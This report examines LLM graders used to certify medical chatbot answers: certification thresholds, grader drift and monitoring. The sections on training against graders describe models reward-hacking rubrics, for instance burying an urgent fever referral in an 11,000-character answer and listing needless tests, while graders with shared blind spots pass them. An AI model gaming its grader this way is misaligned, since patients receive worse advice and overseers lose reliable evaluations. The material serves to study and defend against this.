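A grader can reject a bad answer and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models look for incomplete answers to patients' questions, meaning answers that omit something a patient needs to stay safe. The clinician and the grader both called one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader flagged missing advice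 on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy).

Only 24.6% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts rested on the same concern. In another 45.2%, the concerns partly overlapped, and in 30.2% they were entirely different. A developer who uses the grader's comments to correct an answer may therefore add the advice about pre-eclampsia and get a pass, even though the warning about falling weights is still missing.

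The graders were also poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one. The graders scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked answers to read at random.

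Adding examples to the prompt made some graders look better without making them more useful. On the HealthBench answers, examples raised GPT-5 Mini's F1 on a three-point scale from 0.54 to 0.67 but lowered its AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. The grader flagged more answers, so it caught 57% of the incomplete ones, up from 39%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 89% to 82%.

The study used GPT-5 Mini to compare the clinicians' reasons with the graders', and GPT-4.1 produced the HealthBench "clinician" verdicts by applying clinicians' criteria. But the graders did even worse on the second dataset, with an AUC of at most 0.56, and there clinicians had recorded the omissions in 540 answers themselves. None of the graders had trained on physicians' scores of completeness, so the study doesn't show whether such training would help.

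### Clearing only confident verdicts

Under selective certification, a grader clears an answer only if its confidence score is above a threshold, and a clinician reads the rest. The method fails if high confidence doesn't mean a low chance of error. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found in *Trust or Escalate* that confidence was too high on two common measures, the probability a model assigns to its verdict and the confidence it states when asked.

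Their alternative simulates several human judges. The grader receives a few of one person's past judgements and predicts that person's verdict on the new case. It repeats this for other people, usually five in all. The confidence score is the average probability of the leading verdict, so it is low when the simulated judges disagree. With GPT-4-turbo as the grader, this at least halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A hospital that kept its physicians' individual scores could try the same approach.

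Jung and colleagues studied people's preferences between two chatbot answers or two summaries of online posts. Their method for setting the threshold also works for certification if an error is defined as an answer that the grader clears but physicians would reject. Suppose physicians score 2,000 randomly chosen answers and find 100 of them unsafe, and the hospital wants at most 2% of cleared answers to be unsafe. The hospital starts with a very strict threshold and counts the unsafe answers that would get through. It then calculates an upper limit, the highest true rate of unsafe answers that would still produce a count this low at least 10% of the time. If the limit is below 2%, the hospital tries a slightly lower threshold, and it stops at the first one that fails.

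| Minimum confidence | Answers cleared | Unsafe answers cleared | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 1,400 | 18 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.80 | 1,700 | 31 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The hospital would choose a threshold of 0.90. The grader would then clear 70% of the answers and leave 30% to clinicians. The 1.8% rate observed at 0.80 could be partly luck, even though it looks acceptable.

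Jung and colleagues measured how often such luck leads to a threshold that misses its target. They wanted a grader to agree with people 90% of the time on which summary was better, and ran the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo met the target in 47.5% of runs when they chose its threshold from the observed error rate alone, and in none without a threshold. Their own method met it in 90.8% of runs and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the cases.

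On the chatbot answers, human judges disagreed more about the cases that the graders declined. On average, 81.5% of judges shared the majority view on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the others. This is encouraging but may not carry over to medicine, because neither the text nor the topic of HealthBench cases usefully predicted where physicians would disagree.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee in this example has a 2% limit and a 90% confidence level. If the hospital repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, then for at least 90% of the thresholds it chose, the true share of unsafe answers among those cleared would be at most 2%. "Unsafe" here means unsafe according to the physicians who scored the sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors that the whole panel shares.

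The limit also applies to the average over all cleared answers. If 95% of cleared answers were about adults and 5% about infants, and 1% of the adult answers and 10% of the infant answers were unsafe, the overall rate would be 1.45%. The hospital would meet its target even though one in ten cleared answers about infants was unsafe. It could set a separate threshold for infants, but it would need enough scored answers about them.

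The target for the share of cleared answers that are unsafe has to be well below the rate among all answers. If 5% of all answers are unsafe, a grader could meet a 5% target by clearing everything. A stricter target needs more evidence. At 90% confidence, a 1% target requires at least 230 cleared answers, none of them unsafe.

A strict target also means more work for clinicians. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that any such method must withhold. For a yes-or-no error it is:

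minimum share withheld = (u − t) / (1 − t)

If 5% of answers are unsafe and the target is to have at most 1% unsafe among those passed, clinicians must read at least 4.0% of all answers. If 15% are unsafe, they must read at least 14.1%. These minimums assume the grader withholds only unsafe answers. A real grader also withholds some safe ones, so it must withhold more to meet the target. The grader in the 1,000-answer example flagged 13.5% of answers, and 1.2% of those it passed were unsafe. A grader with an AUC close to 0.5 would have to send clinicians nearly every answer.

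### Why the guarantee lapses when cases change

The proof assumes that the scored sample and the new cases are random draws from the same population. In the hospital example, the grader cleared 18 of the 100 unsafe answers and 1,382 of the 1,900 safe ones. Suppose the unsafe share rises from 5% to 15%, and the grader, with the same threshold, still clears the same fraction of each kind. Among the next 2,000 answers, it would clear about 54 unsafe ones and 1,237 safe ones. The unsafe share of cleared answers would be 4.2%, more than twice the limit. That share could rise further if the grader also made more mistakes on the new cases while its confidence stayed high.

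A threshold can still work when the chatbots change. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The thresholds met their targets in more than 90% of runs at every level of agreement tested. At the strictest level, though, the graders gave a verdict on only 31.8% of cases.

Kotte's results were much worse. Moving a threshold from one dataset to another broke the error limit in 14 of 16 attempts, and so did a method that adjusts the threshold as results come in. These were non-medical tasks, such as answering trivia questions and finding names in text, and the models' error rates before any withholding were above the target. The two findings are compatible because Jung and colleagues changed the chatbots but kept the same platform and kind of human judgement, while Kotte changed the whole dataset. A hospital that updates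 its chatbot may be closer to Jung's case, and one that borrows another hospital's threshold may be closer to Kotte's.

Kotte also tested a monitor that received the correct result for every case, including the withheld ones. It certified none of the 16 transfers, which was the safe outcome. But in a hospital, clinicians would have to read every answer to supply those results, so the grader would save them no work.

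### Tests in medicine

No trial published in 2026 appears to have let a grader clear medical answers without a clinician, but related methods are advancing. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that sends uncertain cases to a second form of automated evaluation before withholding a verdict, so the grader can decide more of them within the same error limit. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which some commercial suppliers don't provide. The paper also leaves graded and subjective evaluation, which accounts for much of the scoring of medical answers, to future work.

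*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) concerns AI systems that make diagnoses, but its approach could also suit graders. It distinguishes asking for missing information from handing a case to a clinician. If an answer is hard to judge because nobody gave the patient's age, asking for it may be quicker than a clinician's review.

The closest medical test is of CARE (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system that highlights possible errors in AI-written medical summaries. A clinician still reads the summary. CARE sets its threshold so that, on average, at most 15% of summaries contain an unsupported sentence that it hasn't highlighted. Across five collections of documents, the actual figure was 5.7% to 12.8%, and CARE highlighted between 8% and 24% of the sentences. Those figures depend on GPT-5's judgement of which sentences were unsupported. On 46 documents that clinicians checked, CARE highlighted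 88% of the unsupported sentences they found.

In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians' detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 60.3% with CARE's help, and the reviews took no longer. This supports using a grader to direct a clinician's attention but not to replace the clinician, because a 15% limit would allow about one summary in seven to contain an unsupported sentence that nobody had checked.

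Catching omissions took far more work than catching unsupported sentences. To keep missed omissions within the same 15% limit, CARE had to highlight 62% to 66% of the sentences in the original records for its two collections of long hospital documents, or about 236 sentences per patient in one collection.

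## What happens when AI systems are built to score well with the grader?

Once developers use a grader's scores to choose or train an AI system, the system's answers shift towards whatever the grader scores too highly. The grader can then pass many more unsafe answers than it did during validation, even though its weights and rubric have not changed.

Suppose that, of the 50 unsafe answers in the earlier set of 1,000, 40 were short and plainly wrong, and the grader passed only 2 of those. The other 10 buried urgent advice under a lot of sensible material, and it passed 8. A developer then trains the chatbot to score higher with this grader, which makes the short wrong answers rarer and the long ones more common. If the chatbot still gives 50 unsafe answers in every 1,000, but 45 of them are now long, the grader will pass about 36 of the 50, and its miss rate will have risen from 20% to over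 70%.

Choosing among finished systems by their scores has a similar but weaker effect than training, which repeats this selection many thousands of times. If a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest score, that version is probably good, but the grader's errors probably also raised its score.

### Training against a medical rubric, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, receives a score for each (the reward), and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the experiments for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote eight answers to each of 64 medical questions. A grader checked each answer against a rubric for that question and marked every criterion as met or not met. The reward was the share of available points that the answer earned, after any deductions:

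reward = (points for good features − points for listed faults) / total points for good features

The training program then compared the eight answers to each question. It made those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. After 300 rounds, the grader had scored about 150,000 answers.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. One criterion is whether the answer makes the correct decision about emergency care, and the others cover things like fluids and how to take a temperature. An answer that gets the decision right and meets three other criteria scores 0.4. One that gets the decision wrong but meets six others scores 0.6, so training favours it. Learning to add a reminder about fluids is also much easier for a small model than learning when a fever is an emergency.

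### Experiments in which scores rose and answers got worse

No medical experiment appears to have shown physicians' ratings stalling or falling while the grader's score rose. The two closest experiments used other language models to judge the trained systems.

In the first study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 12,500 medical questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. They checked both graders against a panel of three leading models from different developers. On answers written before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92.1%.

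When GPT-4o-mini was the grader during training, the score it gave the model rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to mark as met. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits at first, and 65% later. GPT-4o-mini's overall error rate was lower, because new credits are only part of what it marks. The agreement measured before training did not predict the rise in rejected credits. When GPT-OSS-120B was the grader, the share of new credits that all three panel members rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

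A more accurate grader did not make up for flaws in the rubric. The panel preferred the answers of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including particular content, and less than 9% was for criteria that checked whether claims were true or faults were absent.

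The second experiment, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had not supplied the training rewards, to score all answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" used the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" used the consensus criteria that physicians had written, which were not used in training.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
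|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Judged on coverage alone, the trained model improved. But when the message was "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in a long answer. Two models that compared answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's answer more often, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

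The experiment also shows how training an AI system can make a grader less reliable. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training, and nearly half afterward, a grader from the same model family as the training grader passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. A developer who checked the new system with that grader would have underestimated the damage.

Cutting answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Grouping the criteria helped more. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, so a reminder about fluids can't compensate for a wrong decision in the same group. A failure clause also withholds the points if the answer does something specified as unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care. Even the best version scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because an answer could still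 earn points in one group after failing another.

Other studies found that physicians did prefer the trained system. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a Gemini model in simulated clinics. Clinicians then compared it with the original on 97 cases without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained model on every aspect of care they rated, most strongly on how thoroughly it gathered information. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), three clinicians compared answers to 521 questions and found that more had improved than worsened. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports a large gain for a therapy chatbot, but the result comes from one clinician's ratings of 20 sessions.

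Training against a grader can therefore produce real improvements, but these studies don't show how long they last. A system may improve at first and get worse later. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Better rubrics may delay or reduce the problem. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports higher benchmark scores after physicians edited the training rubrics, and says the edits made vague criteria harder to exploit. But some of the largest gains were on HealthBench, which also relies on an automated grader.

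### A rubric that takes nothing away for needless tests

The Grey Matters management rubric has a similar weakness. In the 2026 *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% on cases graded with this rubric, and physicians scored 34%. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the Substack writer allenlimd, argues that the rubric rewards listing more than it rewards judgement. *Science* also published the critique as an online letter.

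The first question asks how to investigate involuntary weight loss, and its rubric offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as screening for food insecurity. Answers lose no points for unnecessary or wrong tests. Suppose each item is worth one point, and a physician names six well-chosen steps while an AI system lists 40, including 15 from the rubric and an unnecessary biopsy. The AI system would score 15 points to the physician's 6, even though a patient who followed its list would have a biopsy they didn't need. A question on antibiotics is an exception, since it gives no points for certain wrong choices.

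The critique identifies a real flaw but doesn't show how much of the 55-point gap it caused. Measuring that would require rescoring the same answers with deductions for needless tests. The physicians' scores came from an earlier study, so differences between the groups of graders may also have contributed to the gap. o1-preview is unlikely to have learned to exploit this rubric, because the cases were not public. It may just tend to write long answers, which the rubric happens to reward.

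*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this kind of incentive by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test raised the reward by only 0.3 points, a smaller change than rewording an answer without changing its meaning produced. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without analysing it raised it by 7.3. With failure clauses, adding the needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

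The critique appears online without a reply from Brodeur and colleagues. It notes that they warned that existing tests may overstate how well AI would handle messy clinical data. Brodeur, Buckley and Kanjee, who worked on the *Science* study, also co-wrote the PrecepTron paper. In that paper, Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that earlier rubrics may have allowed models to "game the rubric".

Training a grader on physicians' scores can't correct this flaw. The physicians who scored the Grey Matters answers had to follow the rubric too, so they could not deduct points for a needless biopsy. A grader that matched them perfectly would not deduct any either.

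### An OpenAI benchmark, grader and winner

A grader might also favour a system because the same company developed both. Reviewers raised this concern about a comparison of general-purpose and specialised medical AI that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. An early version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested five systems on 500 exam questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 97.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 90.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 87.7%. Two tools marketed to clinicians, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, scored about 75%.

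OpenAI had developed the benchmark, the grader and the winning system. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called this "epistemic circularity". Even if GPT-5 had never seen the questions, the reviewer argued, OpenAI's models might share standards of style and caution that the grader would reward. The reviewer also objected that no physicians had rated the answers blind. OpenAI's validation of GPT-4.1 against physicians could not resolve these objections, because it predated GPT-5.

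Vishwanath and colleagues accepted the objection and made two main changes. They replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They also added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal GPT service. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, and three physicians scored each answer.

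Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. Google's AI Overview averaged 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. All the significant differences were between the first three systems and the last three.

The reviewer still objected because the three new graders were also among the systems being tested, and asked for the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. The authors agreed. In the revised manuscript, they describe the HealthBench results as supplementary and warn that OpenAI's models may have an advantage on that benchmark.

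The main conclusion, that general-purpose models did better than the specialised tools, therefore held when physicians replaced the automated graders. GPT-5.2 came first on HealthBench, but the physicians found no significant difference between it and Gemini or Claude. HealthBench could be favouring OpenAI's models, although the two tests also used different questions.

The questions in the physicians' test came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT service, so they may favor general-purpose chatbots. The physicians also agreed poorly on individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of their scores were within a point of each other.

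### Why graders without self-preference can share blind spots

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to give higher scores to answers from its own model. To test for it, Buckley and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answer the same cases and then grade all three sets of answers. Self-preference in GPT-5 would mean that it scored its own answers higher, relative to the others, than Gemini and Claude did. The researchers found no systematic effect across four tasks, though one task had only six cases. But *CliCARE* (2025), a study of AI for cancer records, reports self-preference, as does the Rwandan study for two of its graders.

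Buckley and colleagues' test compares graders with one another, so it can't reveal an error that they all make. Suppose physicians would give a set of long, unfocused answers 6 out of 10, but all three graders give them 9, whichever model wrote them. The test would show no grader scoring its own answers higher than the others do, yet all the scores would be three points too high. If a developer trained a chatbot against one of these graders, the chatbot would write more answers like these, and the other two graders' scores would wrongly indicate that it had improved.

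Some evidence suggests that graders share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria from their medical and science experiments by type of error. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same. Both graders gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required point. Both are OpenAI models, so the similarity may not extend to graders from other companies. But in Rwanda, graders from several developers all missed the demographic bias that doctors had found.

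## What signs would show that a grader has become unreliable?

A grader's scores can stop matching clinicians' judgement for four reasons: someone changed the grader or its prompt, the questions or patients changed, the AI system it grades changed, or the medical standard changed. The right fix depends on the cause, but a hospital is likely to notice a change in the pass rate first, and several of these causes could produce that.

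A grader with frozen weights, such as a hospital's own copy of PrecepTron, can still fall out of date. When the cases it receives change, its scores may agree less with people's, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift."

A grader that the hospital uses through a company's interface can fall out of date in the same way, and the company can also replace the underlying model. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation software, treats unannounced replacement of its grader as a long-term risk. Each run of that system records which grader it used, the grader's mean and median scores, and how often it raised an alert, so engineers can compare the run with earlier ones.

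The system under test can also change without notice. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on consumer health chatbots, lists parts that may change this way, including model versions, the developer's standing instructions, the routing of questions between models, safety filters and memory features.

### How far scores move when the grader changes

Changing a grader's prompt can reverse its verdicts. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhu had ChatGPT grade the same eight outputs under three versions of the grading prompt. Under the original version, all eight failed a format check and averaged 0 points out of 10. Under the two later versions, none failed, and the averages were 8 and 10. Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens. Zhu also changed the prompts of the systems being graded. When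 those prompts implied the required format instead of stating it, the number of outputs that broke it rose from 8 of 48 to 34 of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. A change in scores alone therefore doesn't show whether the grader's prompt or the system's prompt was edited.

A grader's scores can change a lot when its underlying model is updated. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty commercial models review papers submitted to the next ICLR conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the main sample as worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% that way. Human reviewers favored accepting 31%, so the older version was too lenient and the newer one too strict. In a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions, and no paper went from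 reject to accept. Even when told to accept about 30% of papers, one version accepted 92% and the other 12%.

The two Opus versions still ranked a set of 57 papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73. A team that used the grader to compare systems might have noticed little difference, as long as it scored every system with the same version, but a hospital that approved systems above a fixed score would have needed a new threshold.

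Newer graders are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open models on research proposals whose flaws reviewers had already identified, and each pair changed in a different way:

| Model | What changed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | More lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, mostly across the board | Recalibrate the scores |
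| Gemma | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Re-score everything, or keep the old version |
| Mistral | Gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new version |

Mistral kept writing a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading its comments would have had no reason to suspect a fault. The correction curves that Rouillard and colleagues fitted in South Africa couldn't correct Gemma's change, because such curves can't reverse the order of two answers. Even for Qwen, a correction fitted to all the proposals fixed the average but explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores had moved.

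Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 gradings to check a new version of a grader before it goes into use. They check whether the scores have bunched on one value, whether the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, and whether more than 10% of the items have crossed the cut-off. They set the exact limits after seeing part of their data, which makes the check less convincing, though it also gave a sensible diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the test items crossed the cut-off, compared with 33% in the larger pool of proposals. A small fixed set of items can therefore reveal a change but badly understate its size.

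Upgrading the grader is not a safe default either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared eight graders, including four successive releases of one commercial model, and reported that the only dependable gain in accuracy came from replacing the smallest open model with the next size up.

None of these experiments used medical answers. Whether a research paper deserves acceptance is a less precise question than whether an answer names the correct dose, so medical graders with narrow criteria may be steadier. No preprint study seems to have tracked a medical grader's agreement with clinicians over months or years. Li and colleagues note in their review that many studies show agreement with experts but provide little information about reproducibility in use. So nobody can say how fast a medical grader normally declines or how often a hospital needs to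 check one.

### Outdated medical knowledge

Medical advice sometimes reverses. Doctors tightly controlled the blood sugar of critically ill patients until the NICE-SUGAR trial found in 2009 that this led to more deaths than conventional control.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models reject superseded advice. They took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each, for example by changing an age limit or replacing a drug. They then built 4,290 patient scenarios, half with the current advice and half with the outdated version, and asked seven models to endorse or reject the advice.

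GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. The much smaller Ministral-8B rejected the most outdated advice, 80%. Deciding whether to endorse advice is close to a grader's job, although these models were not acting as graders, and each endorsement of outdated advice corresponds to a false pass.

The study is weaker evidence about outdated memory than its title suggests. The researchers invented the outdated versions, and some may never have been standard advice. A model that tends to accept plausible recommendations would produce the same pattern of high endorsement and low rejection, even if it had memorized no old guidelines. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

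Supplying the current guideline only partly solved the problem. When Wu and colleagues added relevant recommendations to the prompt, the models endorsed more of the current advice, but Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B became worse at rejecting the outdated versions. Among the pairs where Ministral-8B endorsed at least one version, it endorsed both in 34% without the added recommendations and 40% with them. Adding preference training (DPO) reduced this to 10%. However, the researchers had trained the model until it memorised the same 195 pairs, so the result doesn't show that it could handle a new guideline.

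### What each signal detects and misses

When an anchor set is re-scored, the answers and the physicians' scores stay fixed, so a lasting shift in the grader's scores means that the grader, its prompt or its settings have changed. A few verdicts will differ between runs even if nothing has changed. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports five repeated runs of 12 models with three prompts, in which the least consistent combination of model and prompt gave matching verdicts 95.5% of the time. One Gemini model in Guo's study was less consistent, moving 5 of about 24 papers across the cutoff when it was run again. A hospital should therefore score its anchor set several times at the start to learn how much its own grader normally varies.

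Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined how to tell a real shift from this noise. A common method compares the most recent anchor scores with the original ones every time a new score arrives, and raises an alarm when the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In simulations on chatbot answers, this method raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

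Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets, at each re-scored anchor, that the grader has become stricter:

new stake = old stake × [1 + bet × (usual gap − current gap)]

The gap is the grader's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets win nothing on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Li ran ten such bets side by side, one for each direction of change on each of five scoring criteria, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10% however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose the bet is 1 and the grader now scores every anchor 0.2 lower than usual on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled gap falls by 0.1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1, and the 49th anchor takes the stake past 100 and triggers the alarm.

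The method needs many anchors, re-scored often. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs if it had 200 anchors and re-scored one after every five new answers. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60. Having too few anchors can also cause the monitor to mistake a change in the grader for a change in the chatbot. In a test with a simulated, much stricter grader, the sparse schedule led the monitor to report in 48 of 60 runs that the chatbot had got worse.

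Li's separate alarm for the chatbot reacts only to falling scores, so a grader that becomes more lenient can't set it off. In certification, a lenient grader is more dangerous than a harsh one, so a hospital would need alarms for both rising and falling scores.

An anchor set can't show how a grader handles kinds of answers that the set doesn't contain. It may also fail to test whether the grader notices small changes that affect an answer's quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that graders scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after an edit that didn't affect quality, but only 0.319 for changing it after a small edit that did. Some of the anchors could therefore come in pairs, such as one answer with the correct dose of a drug and the same answer with ten times that dose.

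The hospital can compare new inputs with the validation inputs without a clinician. It can track patients' ages and languages, question topics, and the length and style of the answers. A jump in questions about infants would be visible within days. But the comparison can't show whether the grader scores those questions accurately, and it would miss a chatbot that writes in the same style but has begun to recommend the wrong dose. The hospital still has some reason to treat new questions as a warning, because Singh and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that every trained grader they tested lost some accuracy on questions absent from its training.

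Disagreement among graders is also easy to monitor. If two graders normally differ on 8% of answers and then differ on 15%, one of them may have changed, or the new answers may be harder to judge. The level of disagreement means little by itself. In a single comparison, with no drift involved, Buckley and colleagues found that three commercial graders gave the same landmark answers average scores of 74%, 59% and 57%. Graders can also all agree and be wrong, as they were about demographic bias in Rwanda. If they all learned the same guideline, they will keep agreeing after it becomes outdated.

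Tracking the pass rate takes no extra work, but the rate can stay flat while safety gets much worse. In the earlier example, the grader passed 10 of 50 unsafe answers and 855 of 950 safe ones, for a pass rate of 86.5%. Suppose the chatbot now gives 100 unsafe answers per 1,000, and a more lenient grader passes 50 of them along with 815 of the 900 safe ones. The pass rate is still 86.5%, but five times as many unsafe answers get through.

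A hospital can measure how often its grader passes unsafe answers by having clinicians score a random sample of current answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then comparing their scores with those verdicts. This audit can detect errors whatever their cause, but it doesn't identify the cause. Unsafe answers are also rare enough that a small sample may contain hardly any, and clinicians who work from the original rubric will miss a change in the medical standard.

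Clinicians can check for a change in medical standards by re-reading old answers and judging them by today's standard. If they now fail answers that the original panel passed, the physicians' original scores may be out of date, or the new readers may simply be stricter. To help distinguish the two, the set should include topics on which no guideline has changed. If scores fall on those topics too, stricter readers probably explain the difference.

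Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to check for, but they come after the harm. Many harms are never reported, because a patient who followed bad advice may not know that it was bad, so a period without reports is poor evidence that a grader is safe. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, suggest a national database of problems with language models in healthcare. Pooling reports would help identify rare failures, which might occur only once at any one hospital.

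| Signal | Grader or prompt changed | Questions or patients changed | Graded AI changed | Medical standard changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring an anchor set | Yes | No | No | No |
| Comparing inputs | No | Yes, but not the effect on accuracy | Only if style or length changed | No |
| Disagreement among graders | Often, if only one changed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Pass rate | Often, without the cause | Often, without the cause | Often, without the cause | No |
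| Audit sample | Yes, if errors increase | Yes, if errors increase | Yes, if errors increase | Only if clinicians apply the new standard |
| Re-reading old cases | No | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | Late and incomplete | Late and incomplete | Late and incomplete | Late and incomplete |

### A pass rate that rises from 86.5% to 91%

Suppose the grader from the earlier example scores 20,000 of a hospital chatbot's answers each month, and the share it passes rises from 86.5% to 91%. With this many answers, chance can't plausibly explain the rise.

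Fewer unsafe answers can't account for the whole rise in the pass rate. At validation, the grader wrongly flagged 10% of safe answers. If it still did, the pass rate would be only 90% even if the chatbot never gave another unsafe answer. At that rate, a grader that had stopped catching unsafe answers would pass only 90.5% of answers. The grader must therefore be passing a larger share of the safe answers, because it has become more lenient or because the answers have become easier to pass.

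Three tests can distinguish between the four remaining explanations. The figures in the last column are invented, and all are consistent with a 91% pass rate. Before the rise, 1.2% of passed answers were unsafe.

| Explanation | Grader re-scores the anchor set | Current chatbot answers the old questions | Unsafe share of passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader became more lenient | More passes | More passes | 2.7% |
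| Questions became easier | No change | No change | 0.4% |
| Chatbot became safer and clearer | No change | More passes | 0.4% |
| Chatbot learned what the grader overrates | No change | More passes | 4.0% |

The hospital can re-grade the anchor set first because this is quick and needs no new work from clinicians. If the grader passes more of the anchors than its normal variation allows, it has changed, and the hospital should check its records for a new model version or an edited prompt. If the anchor scores are steady, the hospital can have the current chatbot answer the validation set questions and the same grader score the answers. A pass rate that stays near 86.5% points to easier questions, and a higher one points to a change in the chatbot.

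In the last two explanations in the table, the grader is unchanged and the chatbot's scores have risen, either because the chatbot is safer or because its developer trained it against this grader or a similar one. About 4 of every 910 passed answers would be unsafe in the first case, but the number could be 36 in the second. Only clinicians can find out which explanation is true, by reading a random sample of passed answers without knowing that the grader passed them.

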